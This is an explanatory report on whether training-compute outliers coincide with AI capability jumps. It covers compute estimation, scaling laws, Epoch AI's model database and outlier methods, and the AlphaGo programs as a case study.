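# Training-compute outliers and AI capability jumps: what the historical record shows

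## Training compute, capability jumps and the records of both

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train an AI model. It is measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations, such as additions and multiplications. Researchers write the totals as powers of ten, so 1e24 FLOP is a 1 followed by 24 zeros. In *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning*, Sevilla, Heim and colleagues (2022) found that the compute used to train important models doubled roughly every 20 months until about 2010 and roughly every six months after that. Most models lie near the trend of their time. Compute outliers are the few that lie ten or even a hundred times above it.

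The history of AI also includes capability jumps, advances that struck specialists at the time as unusually large. These jumps may or may not coincide with the compute outliers, so there are four possibilities for any one model. It can be both an outlier and a jump, which is the pattern to expect if scale drives the jumps. It can be an outlier without being a jump, when a developer uses far more compute than its peers but few people find the resulting model remarkable. It can be a jump on ordinary compute, in which case the advance came from something else, such as a better architecture or better data. Most models are neither.

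Models that are neither compute outliers nor capability jumps still matter because the base rate, the share of non-outliers that are jumps, depends on them. If six in ten outliers were jumps, that would be striking against a base rate of one in fifty but unremarkable against a base rate of one in two.

### Estimating training compute

Much of the historical evidence comes from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI and keeps a public database of models. When a developer has published a compute figure, Epoch's staff enter it. Otherwise, they mostly estimate it using one of two methods, according to Epoch's *Estimation*.

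One method is to count the operations. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, give the usual rule for language models. A model's parameters are the numbers that training adjusts, and a token is a word or a piece of one. Running one token through the model takes about one multiplication and one addition per parameter, so 2 FLOP. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about twice as much again, another 4. The total is therefore

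training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The rule applies to dense models, which use every parameter to process every token. For a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its parameters for each token, Epoch counts only the active ones. The rule also omits some computation that grows with the length of text the model reads at once, which Kaplan and colleagues left out because it was small for the models they studied.

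The other method starts from the hardware, multiplying chip time by the chip's peak speed and by utilisation, the fraction of that peak the training run achieved. Epoch puts typical utilisation for large runs at 30 to 50%.

Epoch AI's *Records*, the guide to the database's fields, has both calculations for Llama 2 70B, a language model that Meta released in 2023. The model has 70 billion parameters and went once through 2 trillion tokens:

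6 × 70e9 × 2e12 = 8.4e23 FLOP

Meta also reported 1,720,320 hours of GPU time, on chips with a peak of about 312 trillion operations per second. With an assumed utilisation of 40%:

311.84e12 × 1,720,320 × 3,600 × 0.40 = 7.7e23 FLOP

The two estimates are within about 10% of each other, partly because 40% utilisation was a lucky assumption. Assuming 30% would give 5.8e23 FLOP, and 50% would give 9.7e23. Still, the order of magnitude is not in serious doubt for a model this well documented. Many developers publish far less, and Epoch gives its estimates error bands that range from a factor of 3 to a factor of about 30.

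When developers disclose almost nothing about a model, Epoch falls back on inferring its training compute from benchmark scores, based on how much compute other models needed to score as well. Using these estimates to study whether compute predicts capability would be circular. Epoch advises excluding them from such studies, and its database records the estimation method, so users can filter them out.

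### Pretraining, loss and scaling laws

Developers train a modern language model in stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token across a very large body of text. Post-training then makes the model usable through fine-tuning on chosen examples and reinforcement learning, which rewards good outputs. Pretraining has historically used most of the compute. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), a paper on using compute figures in regulation, recommends counting only the pretraining run, partly because scaling laws describe this stage. However, it acknowledges that fine-tuning can raise capabilities significantly.

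Pretraining loss is the model's average error when it predicts text it has not seen. More exactly, it is the average of the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that really came next. A model with a loss of 2, in natural-log units, typically gives the right token a probability of about 14%. Lower is better. (Perplexity, another common measure, is the same quantity before taking the logarithm.)

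Kaplan and colleagues trained language models of many sizes and found that loss falls as a smooth power law in compute, L ∝ C^(−0.05), over about eight orders of magnitude. The exponent is small, so ten times the compute cuts the loss by about 11%, a hundred times cuts it by about 21%, and halving the loss would take about a million times the compute. They saw no bend in the curve at the top of their range, though they noted that it must flatten eventually. Later versions of the law add a floor, L∞, which the loss approaches as compute grows. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) uses the form L(C) = L∞ + A·C^(−α) and treats the law as a local fit to data, since different training regimes have different slopes.

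The curve assumes a developer who has enough data and chooses a model size that suits the compute budget, a condition that matters for very large runs. A developer who splits the budget badly between model size and data will land above the curve, with a higher loss than the same compute could have achieved. Better training methods get more out of each FLOP. "Effective compute" accounts for this by multiplying training compute by an efficiency factor.

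A smooth scaling law still allows jumps, because an outlier moves far along the curve in one release. When compute doubles every six months, a model with ten times the trend's compute has as much as the trend would reach about 20 months later. If nothing else changed, it would also reach its loss about 20 months ahead of trend. It is harder to say whether anyone would notice, because people judge models on tasks, and task performance does not follow loss uniformly.

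Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier scaling study and found that scores improved smoothly and predictably as loss fell on only 18 of them (39%). On some of the other tasks, larger models did worse, or scores rose and then fell. Others showed only noise or no trend. A few showed what the paper calls breakthrough scaling, with little progress for a long stretch and then a steep climb. On such a task, an outlier that sits exactly on the loss curve will still look like a jump if it crosses the slow stretch in one step, or like a waste of money if it stops just short of the climb.

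The 39% comes from one set of models and tests, so it can't be assumed to hold for others. Lourie and colleagues also found that the pattern for a single task can depend on the set-up, so some of the irregularity comes from the tests. CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, produced a curve that rose and fell in one study and a clean scaling law in another. The two studies differed in details such as the number of answer choices.

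*Small-Scale Experiments* (2026), however, reports earlier work in which models with equal pretraining loss had equal capabilities, despite differences in size, architecture and tokenizer (the component that cuts text into tokens), as long as the pretraining data stayed the same. This is still consistent with the findings of Lourie and colleagues, because loss can determine what a model is able to do even if no one can predict which capabilities a given loss will bring. The result also applies only to pretrained models. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) points out that post-training can substantially change task performance without changing pretraining compute, so two models built from the same pretraining run can be received very differently.

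### Epoch AI's database

The database began as the dataset for Epoch AI's *Compute trends across three eras of machine learning* (Sevilla et al., 2022), which covered 123 milestone systems and the compute used to train each. A system qualified as a milestone if it had major historical influence, significantly improved on the state of the art, or had more than 1,000 citations. The best-known earlier analysis, by Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez of OpenAI in 2018, used 15 systems.

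The database has since grown to 3,731 models. Only 1,429 of them, 38%, have a figure for training compute. Getting into the database is fairly easy: the model must include a learned component, somebody must really have trained it, and reliable documentation must exist. The narrower category is "notable", which covers 1,128 models. Epoch AI's *Inclusion* lists the ways to qualify:

- state-of-the-art performance, usually on a recognised benchmark
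- more than 5,000 citations
- more than a million monthly users
- a training cost above $1 million in 2023 dollars, or above 1% of the cost of the most expensive model to date if that is higher
- historical significance, or a comparable case in the judgement of Epoch's staff

The citation threshold has changed since early 2024, when 1,000 citations were still enough under Epoch AI's *Epoch Database Guide*. Analyses from different years therefore draw on somewhat different sets of models.

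The cost criterion is useful here because it includes expensive models whether or not their results were impressive. Without it, the record would tend to omit large runs that disappointed. Cheap models can't qualify this way, so the ones included are mostly those that succeeded, which is a selection bias. Coverage is best for language and vision models since 2018 and sparse before 2010, a period for which Epoch had only 215 models as of June 2026.

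The compute figure for each model covers only the final training run that produced it. In principle this means pretraining plus fine-tuning, but a separate figure for fine-tuning exists for only 260 models. The figures omit failed runs, small-scale experiments and models that the developer never released. In 2022, the reason was that researchers rarely published how much compute they had used for anything except the final run.

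The missing part, compute used outside final training runs, is large. Denain and Wu (2026) estimate in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* that final runs took 9.6% of the roughly $5 billion that OpenAI spent on research and development compute in 2024. The shares were 22.6% for MiniMax and 12.3% for Z.ai, two much smaller Chinese developers that disclosed their spending when they went public. These are shares of spending, and experiments tend to use chips less efficiently than final runs do, so final runs probably account for a somewhat higher share of the operations performed. The comparison covers only three companies, and the error bars are wide.

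Leaving out exploration would not affect which models stand out if every developer spent the same multiple of its final run on it. The ratio varies by slightly more than a factor of two across these companies, which is small compared with the gap for a model a hundred times above its trend. Leaving out the computation behind synthetic data, which is training text written by another model, may be a bigger problem, because a modest final run can benefit from a great deal of computation that isn't counted in its own entry.

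### What counts as a capability jump

A capability jump is either an advance that specialists recognised at the time as unusually large or a score well above the trend on a capability measure. The definition needs both criteria. No single test covers a Go program, an image classifier and a chatbot, so for most of the history the only evidence is what specialists said when the model appeared. Fashion and publicity can sway those reactions. They affect scores less, but broad scores exist only for recent language models.

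The main one is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines results from 41 benchmarks into one number per model, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*. The method comes from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) and adapts item response theory, which educational testers developed to compare students who had sat different exams. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the formula:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

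Here C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and a is the benchmark's slope, which determines how fast scores change around C = D, where the expected score is 50%. Epoch fits all three together from a table of models' benchmark scores, then sets the scale so that Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet has 130 points and OpenAI's GPT-5 has 150.

A single benchmark is a poor guide to capability jumps because the change in score depends on the benchmark's slope. WeirdML and ARC-AGI have the same difficulty on Epoch's scale but very different slopes. A model that goes from 140 to 150 ECI points should rise from 39% to 59% on WeirdML and from 25% to 72% on ARC-AGI. The same gain in general capability therefore looks more than twice as big on ARC-AGI.

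Epoch fits the ECI without using compute or release dates, so the index is a fair way to compare compute with capability, at least for models whose compute estimates do not themselves come from benchmarks. But its precision is limited. In the Epoch AI table of scores, which starts with models from February 2023, the original GPT-4 scores 126, with a 90% interval from 121 to 130, and Claude Fable 5, from June 2026, scores 162, with an interval from 159 to 166. The highest score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, so the interval for Fable 5 spans more than five months of progress. A lead of two or three points over the trend is therefore weak evidence of a jump.

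Anthropic has its own version, the AECI, which it introduced in the system card (the published safety and testing report) for Claude Mythos Preview. It fitted the same kind of statistical model to data from about 300 AI models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. Few models and benchmarks link the internal results to the public ones, so AECI scores are not directly comparable with Epoch's. To look for acceleration, Anthropic fits two straight lines to the scores of its successive best models, one before a chosen date and one after, and divides the later slope by the earlier. Anthropic worries most about the choice of benchmarks, since a different reasonable selection could raise or lower a new model's score. It also had few tests hard enough to estimate its strongest model's score precisely.

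## How a model is classed as a compute outlier

Training compute grows so fast that no fixed amount stays unusual for long. A model is an outlier only relative to a comparison group, the set of models that supplies the trend. Sevilla and colleagues needed a rule for this in their 2022 paper, because they wanted to separate what they called large-scale models from the rest of their dataset. Their procedure has five steps:

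1. Take the base-10 logarithm of each model's training compute, so that equal distances stand for equal multiples.
2. For the model in question, collect the models that came out near it in time.
3. Work out the mean and the standard deviation (the typical spread) of their log compute.
4. Compute the model's Z-score, its distance from that mean in standard deviations: Z = (log C − mean) / standard deviation.
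5. Call the model large-scale if it appeared after 2016 and its Z is at least 0.76.

Suppose a model's neighbours average 20 on the log scale, which is 1e20 FLOP, with a standard deviation of 1.5. A model trained with 1e23 FLOP then has a Z of (23 − 20) / 1.5 = 2. The cut-off is 20 + 0.76 × 1.5 = 21.14, or about 1.4e21 FLOP, which is about fourteen times the neighbours' average.

A Z-score threshold of 0.76 is low. If log compute were normally distributed, about 22% of models would exceed it, and 19 of the paper's 79 models from 2016 to 2022 did. The threshold is reasonable for the paper's purpose, which required enough large corporate models to fit a trend line, but it is loose for identifying the few exceptionally large training runs.

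Sevilla and colleagues say they first picked out the large-scale models by eye and then chose a threshold that reproduced their selection. They also tried thresholds of 0.6 and 0.54, which enlarged the group from 20 models to 26 and 32. The choice had little effect on the group's doubling time, which was 10.3, 10.7 and 11.6 months respectively. It matters much more to a study of individual models, because twelve of them count as outliers only at the lower thresholds. The paper lists the image generator DALL-E, the poker program Libratus and OpenAI Five, which played the video game Dota 2, among the models that could reasonably be classed either way.

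The paper is also inconsistent about what counts as near in time, using a window of 1.5 years either side of the model in one place and 2 years in another. A wider window includes more of the underlying growth in compute, which increases the spread and tends to lower the Z-score of a model that stands out. The difference probably matters only for borderline cases.

### GPT-3 and AlphaGo Zero against two trends

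Sevilla and colleagues split the models into groups and fitted a separate trend to each. How far a model stands out depends heavily on which trend it is measured against. This is clear for GPT-3, the OpenAI language model of May 2020 that could pick up a task from a few examples, and for AlphaGo Zero, the DeepMind program of October 2017 that learned Go by playing against itself.

The regular-scale trend rises from 3e18 FLOP at the start of 2016 to 2e22 in early 2022. That is 3.82 orders of magnitude in about 6.1 years, or 0.63 a year. GPT-3 came out 4.4 years into the period and AlphaGo Zero 1.8 years into it, so the trend values at their release dates are

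GPT-3: 3e18 × 10^(0.63 × 4.4) ≈ 1.8e21 FLOP

AlphaGo Zero: 3e18 × 10^(0.63 × 1.8) ≈ 4.1e19 FLOP

GPT-3 took 3.1e23 FLOP to train, about 170 times the trend value. AlphaGo Zero was listed in the 2022 dataset at roughly 3.4e23 FLOP, about 8,000 times the trend value.

The large-scale trend rises from 4e21 FLOP in September 2015 to 8e23 in early 2022, which is 2.30 orders of magnitude in 6.4 years, or 0.36 a year. Now the values are

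GPT-3: 4e21 × 10^(0.36 × 4.7) ≈ 2.0e23 FLOP

AlphaGo Zero: 4e21 × 10^(0.36 × 2.1) ≈ 2.3e22 FLOP

GPT-3 used far more compute than ordinary research models, but at only 1.6 times the trend for flagship projects, it was unremarkable among them. AlphaGo Zero was extreme by both standards, at about 15 times the flagship trend.

These ratios are rough because the published end points have only one significant figure, but rounding can't explain a change from 170 to 1.6. However, GPT-3 is close to the large-scale trend partly because Sevilla and colleagues fitted that trend to models they had selected for being large, including GPT-3.

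The result for AlphaGo Zero has a more serious problem, because a later table from Epoch AI puts its training compute at 6.5e20 FLOP, about 500 times less than the figure in the 2022 dataset. With the later figure, AlphaGo Zero is 16 times above the regular-scale trend and 35 times below the large-scale one. The same table lists AlphaGo Master, a closely related program, at 3.4e20 FLOP. But *Tracking large-scale AI models* (Rahman, Owen and You, 2024), also published by Epoch AI, had named these two programs as the first trained with more than 1e23 FLOP, over ten times more than anything before them.

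The table has no explanation for the change. A likely one is that the new figure covers only the updates to the neural network and leaves out the games AlphaGo Zero played against itself to generate its training data. If so, both numbers may be right but measure different things, and the larger one is the better measure of how much computation it took to produce AlphaGo Zero.

### Other comparison groups

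A simpler definition includes only models that used more training compute than any model before them. Whether a model qualifies can depend on whose compute estimates are used, as it does for GPT-3. In the 2022 dataset, GPT-3 did not set a record, because AlphaGo Zero had used slightly more compute. *AI and Compute trend isn't predictive of what is happening* (Lyzhov, 2021) puts GPT-3 at 1.5 times the compute of AlphaGo Zero, which makes it a record. In Epoch's later table, GPT-3 used 2.8 times the compute of the previous joint record holders, the StarCraft program AlphaStar and the Google chatbot Meena.

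Another approach is to take the top few models at each date. Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* (2025) defines frontier models as those in the top ten by training compute at release. For its projections in *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025), Epoch instead counted models that used more than 10% of the largest run's compute, and found a historical median of three a year. Both rules identify models near the frontier, but they don't identify outliers directly, since there is always a top ten, even when all ten models used about as much compute as expected. To find outliers, one has to fit a trend to the frontier models and look for those far above it.

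A fixed threshold is even less suitable for identifying outliers. Rahman and colleagues classed any model trained with more than 1e23 FLOP as large-scale. Such a threshold is convenient for regulators, but 42 models exceeded it in 2023 alone.

Comparing a model only with others in its domain accounts for some fields needing more compute than others. Sevilla and colleagues found that training compute for language models doubled every 4.8 months and reached 2e23 FLOP by early 2022. Following that trend back 20 months gives about 1e22 FLOP at GPT-3's release, so GPT-3 was about 30 times above the language trend. The same calculation isn't possible for AlphaGo Zero, because compute for the 13 game-playing systems is so scattered that the 95% interval for its doubling time runs from −4 to 36 months, where a negative value means that compute was shrinking.

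One can also compare a model with its developer's earlier models. GPT-3 used about 160 times the compute of GPT-2, which OpenAI had released 15 months earlier. But GPT-3 used less than five times the 6.7e22 FLOP that OpenAI had already used to train OpenAI Five, so the jump was mostly in how much compute OpenAI was willing to use for a language model.

| What GPT-3 is compared with | GPT-3's compute as a multiple |
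|---|---|
| Regular-scale trend | 170 |
| GPT-2 | 160 |
| Language-model trend | 30 |
| OpenAI Five | 4.6 |
| Largest earlier model, Epoch AI's later table | 2.8 |
| Large-scale trend | 1.6 |
| Largest earlier model, 2022 dataset | 0.9 |

For a study of capability jumps, the comparisons with the frontier and with the same domain seem the most useful, because specialists judge a new language model against the best ones they already know, and hardly at all against the average model published that year. Comparison with the regular-scale trend instead shows whether somebody used far more compute than researchers normally did.

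### The dispute over growth rates

All of these verdicts also depend on the slope of the trend, which researchers disagreed about sharply for several years. In OpenAI's 2018 analysis *AI and Compute* (also known as *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero*), Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez found that compute in the largest training runs doubled every 3.4 months, or grew roughly tenfold a year. They chose well-known results that used a lot of compute for their time and were reported in enough detail to estimate how much. They also listed some important results that used modest compute, including the original transformer paper, but left them out of the trend.

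The headline comparison in "AI and Compute" was that AlphaGo Zero used 300,000 times as much compute as AlexNet, a 2012 image classifier. That is 18 doublings in 61 months, or one every 3.3 months. The growth rate between these two models alone is nearly the same as the published trend.

Three years later, Lyzhov argued that the trend had ended around the time OpenAI published it. The compute used in the largest training run had doubled about ten times between 2015 and 2018, but less than once between 2018 and 2021. To stay on OpenAI's trend line, a developer would have had to train a model with about 100 times the compute of GPT-3, which Lyzhov estimated would cost between $0.2 billion and $1.5 billion.

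Both results depend heavily on AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero, because points near the ends of a series have the most leverage over a fitted line. The two programs were near the end of OpenAI's series, where a very large model makes the line steeper. In Lyzhov's comparison they were the starting point, so the trend after them looked flat.

Sevilla and colleagues reproduced the fast rate by fitting a single trend to their own data from AlexNet to AlphaZero, another DeepMind game-playing program, from December 2017. This gave a doubling time of 3.7 months, which lengthened to 5.7 months when they extended the data to February 2022. They preferred the explanation that large-scale models had split off in late 2015, while compute for regular models kept doubling about every six months, over the explanation that a single trend had slowed down. They pointed to a break in funding, with rough cost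 estimates of $35 million for AlphaGo Zero and $4.6 million for GPT-3.

The large-scale models may not form a trend at all. Training compute doubled every 3 months across the seven models from late 2015 to the end of 2017, and every 8.7 months across the fifteen after that. This looks at least as much like a brief surge in compute for Go followed by a separate rise in compute for language models. Sevilla and colleagues say they are not confident in the distinction.

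The paper's analysis of record-setting models shows most directly how much two Go programs, AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero, affect the fitted trend. With both included, the doubling time from 2016 to 2022 is 8.5 months, with a 95% interval from 2.3 to 19.3 months. (Elsewhere in the paper it is about a year.) The fitted line accounts for 66% of the variation in log compute. Without the two programs, the doubling time is 7.5 months and the line accounts for 93%. The number of record-setters also rises from seven to nine, because some later models that used less compute than AlphaGo Zero now count as records.

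Under the later estimate in Epoch's table, AlphaGo Zero used only about 1,400 times as much compute as AlexNet. That is a little over ten doublings in the same 61 months, or one every 5.8 months, almost exactly the rate that Sevilla and colleagues found for 2012 to 2022. Changing one estimate removes most of the disagreement, at least in this end-to-end calculation.

Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, as updated on 5 November 2026, gives the most recent figure. It estimates that training compute for frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, doubling every 5.2 months. The estimate follows the top five models and has a 90% interval of four to six times a year. That interval is wide enough that two trends starting from the same point, one growing fourfold a year and the other sixfold, would be nearly a factor of eight apart after five years.

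In Epoch's regression on all 428 notable models since 2010, training compute grows by a factor of 4.7 a year, close to the frontier rate. But the date accounts for only 60% of the variation in log compute, so a model has to be far above the trend line to stand out from the ordinary scatter.

### Comparison with models from the future

The Z-score method compares a model with others released both before it and up to two years after it, so nobody could have computed GPT-3's score when it came out in May 2020.

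Comparing a model's training compute with that of its neighbours in time makes new models look too large, because all of their neighbours are older. If the neighbours are spread evenly over the previous 18 months, they are nine months old on average. With compute growing by 0.6 orders of magnitude a year, they average 0.45 orders of magnitude below the current trend. An ordinary model will therefore look almost three times too large at release, and this excess will shrink as later models fill the other half of its window. The newest models in the 2022 dataset had no later neighbours, so the published analysis was biased in this way for them.

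The method is somewhat biased against the most influential outliers. If a very large model succeeds and other developers copy it, their models enter its window, raise the mean and lower its score. Rahman and colleagues describe Jurassic-1, which came out 15 months after GPT-3, as one of several GPT-inspired models. An equally large model that nobody copied would keep its high score.

A fairer test would fit the trend only to earlier models and extrapolate it to the new model's release date. The trend would be noisier, but the test would measure how surprising the model's compute was at the time.

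### Selection bias

Models were selected for the 2022 dataset based on their results, citations or influence. For models from 2020 onwards, which had not had time to build up citations, Sevilla and colleagues used their own judgement. A very expensive but disappointing model was therefore unlikely to be included, and its developer might not have published a paper about it at all.

The compute outliers missing from the record are all runs that failed, so the record overstates how often outliers were capability jumps. Suppose it holds ten compute outliers, six of which were capability jumps. If five more very large runs failed and were never reported, the true share is six in fifteen, or 40% instead of 60%.

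Epoch's current cost criterion helps with failures that became public, but not with models that developers never revealed. Epoch thinks the largest models of any period are probably publicly known. That is plausible for successful models, which developers want to sell, but they have much less reason to announce a failure.

Many public models have no compute figure. Epoch had estimates for 44 of the 70 notable base models from 2023. Rahman and colleagues found 81 models that they could place above 1e23 FLOP. Another 86 might have been above it, but their developers had not disclosed enough to tell.

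The trend also depends on which papers the dataset includes. Sevilla and colleagues expected a larger dataset to contain more little-cited papers, which tend to describe experiments that use less compute. Adding recent papers of this kind would lower the trend line, so every large model would be further above it even though its own compute had not changed.

### Estimates for closed models

Sevilla and colleagues assumed that most of their compute estimates were right to within a factor of two. Few estimates for the leading closed models since 2023 are that good. Epoch grades its records with three labels, which Epoch AI defines as 90% intervals:

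| Label | Margin either way | Equivalent in frontier growth at 5× a year |
|---|---|---|
| Confident | factor of 3 | 8 months |
| Likely | factor of 10 | 17 months |
| Speculative | factor of 31 | 26 months |

Epoch gives GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, as an example of a speculative record. OpenAI did not disclose how it trained the model, so Epoch used second-hand reports to estimate what hardware OpenAI used and for how long. The central estimate is 2.1e25 FLOP. Taken literally, a factor of 31 either way gives a range from 6.8e23 to 6.5e26 FLOP. That range extends from well below PaLM, a 2022 Google model, to above Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025.

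The true uncertainty about training compute is probably smaller than these labels indicate, because each label reflects the least certain of three values: training compute, parameter count and dataset size. A model can be labelled speculative mainly because nobody knows how many parameters it has. In a separate list of models trained with more than 1e25 FLOP, Epoch AI grades the compute estimate for GPT-4 as "low-precision", one step better than speculative.

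That list, from mid-2025, covers 33 models. Their compute estimates are high-precision for 9, low-precision for 14 and speculative for 10, and 8 of those last 10 have no figure. None of the 9 high-precision estimates is for a model from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. The best-documented large runs are from companies such as Meta, NVIDIA and xAI. Compute is hardest to estimate for the companies behind many of the best-known capability jumps.

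Epoch gives GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in February 2025, 6.4e25 FLOP in one list and 2.1e26 FLOP in its table of notable models. The two figures differ by a factor of 3.3, or about nine months of growth in frontier training compute. An error of that size would still leave GPT-3, which is 170 times above the regular-scale trend, well above it, but it could easily change whether a model falls above or below the frontier trend.

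The compute estimates that Epoch infers from benchmark scores are biased as well as circular. When Epoch tested the method on models whose compute it knew, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. For DeepSeek-V2, a Chinese language model, the method gave 4.6e24 FLOP, when the true figure was 1.0e24. The estimate tends to be too high for a model that performs unusually well for its compute, and too low for one that performs poorly. The method can therefore make a model that achieved a capability jump with ordinary compute look like a compute outlier, and hide a real outlier that performed poorly. Epoch's estimates for Claude 3 Opus, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro all come from this method.

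## AlphaGo to AlphaGo Zero, 2015 to 2017

Between 2015 and 2017 DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory in London, built a series of programs for the board game Go. The early versions brought one of the best-known capability jumps in AI, and the largest training runs came afterwards. Two of the programs are among the most extreme compute outliers in the 2022 dataset.

Go is hard for computers because a player typically has about 250 legal moves each turn and a game lasts about 150 moves, which creates far too many continuations to search in full. Until 2015 the best programs played like strong amateurs. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang et al., 2016) introduced AlphaGo, which had beaten the European champion Fan Hui 5–0 in October 2015. It was the first program to beat a professional on the full board without a handicap, a result that many had thought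 was at least ten years away. In March 2016 a stronger version beat Lee Sedol 4–1 in Seoul while tens of millions of people watched online. *The Concept of 'Cat Face'* (Taylor, 2016) describes Lee as the world's best player.

| Program | Date | Training compute (FLOP) | Elo rating | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Fan | October 2015 | 1e20 to 3e20 | 3,140 | Beat Fan Hui 5–0 |
| AlphaGo Lee | March 2016 | below 8e21 | about 3,500 | Beat Lee Sedol 4–1 |
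| AlphaGo Master | January 2017 | about 1.7e23 | about 4,750 | Beat Ke Jie, the top-ranked player, in May 2017 |
| AlphaGo Zero | October 2017 | 3.4e23 | about 5,100 | Beat AlphaGo Lee 100–0 and Master 89–11 |

A player with an Elo rating 230 points above an opponent's is expected to win about 79% of their games. The ratings for AlphaGo Lee and Master come from a DeepMind (2017) chart and could be off by a few hundred points. AlphaGo Zero's rating is Master's plus 360 points, the lead implied by its 89 wins in 100 games against Master.

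The compute figures for Master and Zero come from the 2022 dataset, in which Master used about half as much compute as Zero and 22 times as much as any earlier model. By those figures, AlphaGo Lee used at most about 8e21 FLOP. A fifth program, AlphaZero, followed in December 2017. It used the same approach to learn chess and shogi (Japanese chess) as well as Go, and needed less compute than AlphaGo Zero.

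### Tree search and the cost of self-play

The first AlphaGo combined neural networks with tree search, which looks ahead by building up a branching record of possible continuations. Its policy network takes a position and gives each legal move a probability. Its value network takes a position and estimates who will win. To choose a move, AlphaGo runs many simulations, each with four steps:

1. Start from the current position and repeatedly follow the move with the highest Q + u. Q is the average result of earlier simulations through that move. The bonus u is proportional to P / (1 + N), where P is the policy network's probability for the move and N is the number of earlier visits.
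2. At the edge of the tree, add the new position and run the policy network on it once, which supplies P for the moves that follow.
3. Evaluate the new position by averaging the value network's estimate with the result of one fast game played out to the end by a much simpler policy.
4. Update Q and N for every move along the path.

The bonus steers the search towards promising moves first, then shrinks as visits accumulate so that the search also tries other moves. When time runs out, AlphaGo plays the move with the most visits.

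DeepMind trained the policy network to predict the moves of strong players in 160,000 games from an online Go server. A copy of the network then played against earlier versions of itself, and training made the moves from won games more likely. The copy won more than 80% of its games against the original. DeepMind then trained the value network on 30 million positions, each from a different self-play game. An earlier value network, trained on multiple positions from each game, had memorised the outcomes because successive positions are nearly identical.

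Silver and colleagues give enough detail to estimate the training compute in two ways. From the published architecture, one pass through the policy network takes about 2.8e9 FLOP. Learning from a position takes about three times as much, or 8.4e9. The main stages are then

learning from human games: 5.4e9 positions × 8.4e9 ≈ 4.6e19 FLOP

training the value network: 1.6e9 positions × 8.4e9 ≈ 1.3e19 FLOP

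playing 30 million games, at one pass per move: about 2e19 FLOP

which comes to about 8e19. The alternative is to start from the hardware. DeepMind used 50 GPUs for about three weeks, one day and one week in the successive stages. If each chip sustained 2 trillion operations per second, a reasonable guess for 2015, the total is

50 × 29 days × 86,400 seconds × 2e12 ≈ 2.5e20 FLOP

The two estimates differ by a factor of three, perhaps because the chips ran less efficiently than assumed. By either estimate, AlphaGo Fan used less than a thousandth of the compute that the 2022 dataset lists for AlphaGo Zero.

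Most of that increase came from a change in how the program played its training games. AlphaGo Zero, which DeepMind described in *Mastering the game of Go without human knowledge* (2017), began with random moves and used no human games. It trained a single network to predict both the winner and the move that the tree search had chosen. Because the search looks ahead, it usually finds better moves than the network would alone. Learning to imitate those moves improves the network, which makes the next search stronger, and the cycle repeats.

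AlphaGo Zero ran a full search of 1,600 simulations for every move of every training game, and each simulation took roughly one pass through the network. The first AlphaGo needed only one pass to pick each move in its 30 million games. Learning from a position takes the equivalent of three passes. If AlphaGo Zero's training used each position about once, playing the games took 1,600 / 3, or about 530, times as much compute as learning from them.

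That ratio is close to the factor of about 520 between Epoch AI's two figures for AlphaGo Zero, so the lower figure very likely leaves out the self-play games. Counting only the compute for updating the networks, AlphaGo Fan took about 6e19 FLOP, so this compute grew only elevenfold between October 2015 and October 2017.

### The order of events

Specialists regarded the Fan Hui match as a jump. Miles Brundage's *AlphaGo and AI Progress* (2016) collected some of the first reactions. Jon Diamond, president of the British Go Association, called it a "large, sudden jump in strength", and the AI researchers Francesca Rossi, Stuart Russell and Bart Selman also found the result notable.

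AlphaGo Fan used roughly 30 to 100 times as much training compute as the regular-scale trend, which stood at about 3e18 FLOP when DeepMind announced the result in January 2016. Sevilla and colleagues start their large-scale trend with this program. The capability jump therefore coincided with a compute outlier, but one much smaller than the two that followed.

Training compute is a poor guide to how strongly people react. Master used at least 20 times as much compute as AlphaGo Lee, and AlphaGo Zero used twice as much as Master. But both arrived after the question that had made Go famous, whether a program could beat the best professionals, was already settled.

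AlphaGo Fan was rated about 1,200 points above Crazy Stone, the strongest older program in DeepMind's tests. AlphaGo Lee was rated roughly 360 points above Fan, Master about 1,250 above Lee, and Zero about 360 above Master. By this measure, Master was as big an advance as the original AlphaGo. It was also the largest compute outlier relative to what came before it. Master would therefore count as a capability jump if jumps were defined by scores, but a definition based on reactions at the time would favour the programs that beat Fan Hui and Lee Sedol.

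The rating gaps depend heavily on games between related programs, which can exaggerate differences in strength. DeepMind was also improving its methods throughout, so we can't attribute all of Master's gain to compute. Still, the gain is much too large to be explained by the likely error in reading the chart.

### What AlphaGo Zero added

In February 2016, it was unclear how much of AlphaGo's strength came from training on human games. Brundage wrote that training it entirely through self-play would be more impressive, and that Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, intended to try. AlphaGo Zero later showed that human games were not needed. Axios' *New AlphaGo AI learns without help from humans* (2017) quotes the DeepMind researchers' finding that the self-taught player beat a human-trained one within the first 24 hours of training. The researchers thought it might be playing in a qualitatively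 different way from people.

The 100–0 win over AlphaGo Lee is the most quoted result, but it is weak evidence of how much stronger AlphaGo Zero was. A player with an 800-point Elo lead wins 99% of games and has about a 37% chance of winning 100 in a row. A larger lead makes a sweep more likely, so the score is consistent with a lead of either 1,000 or 2,000 points. The 89–11 result against Master is more useful and implies a much smaller gain.

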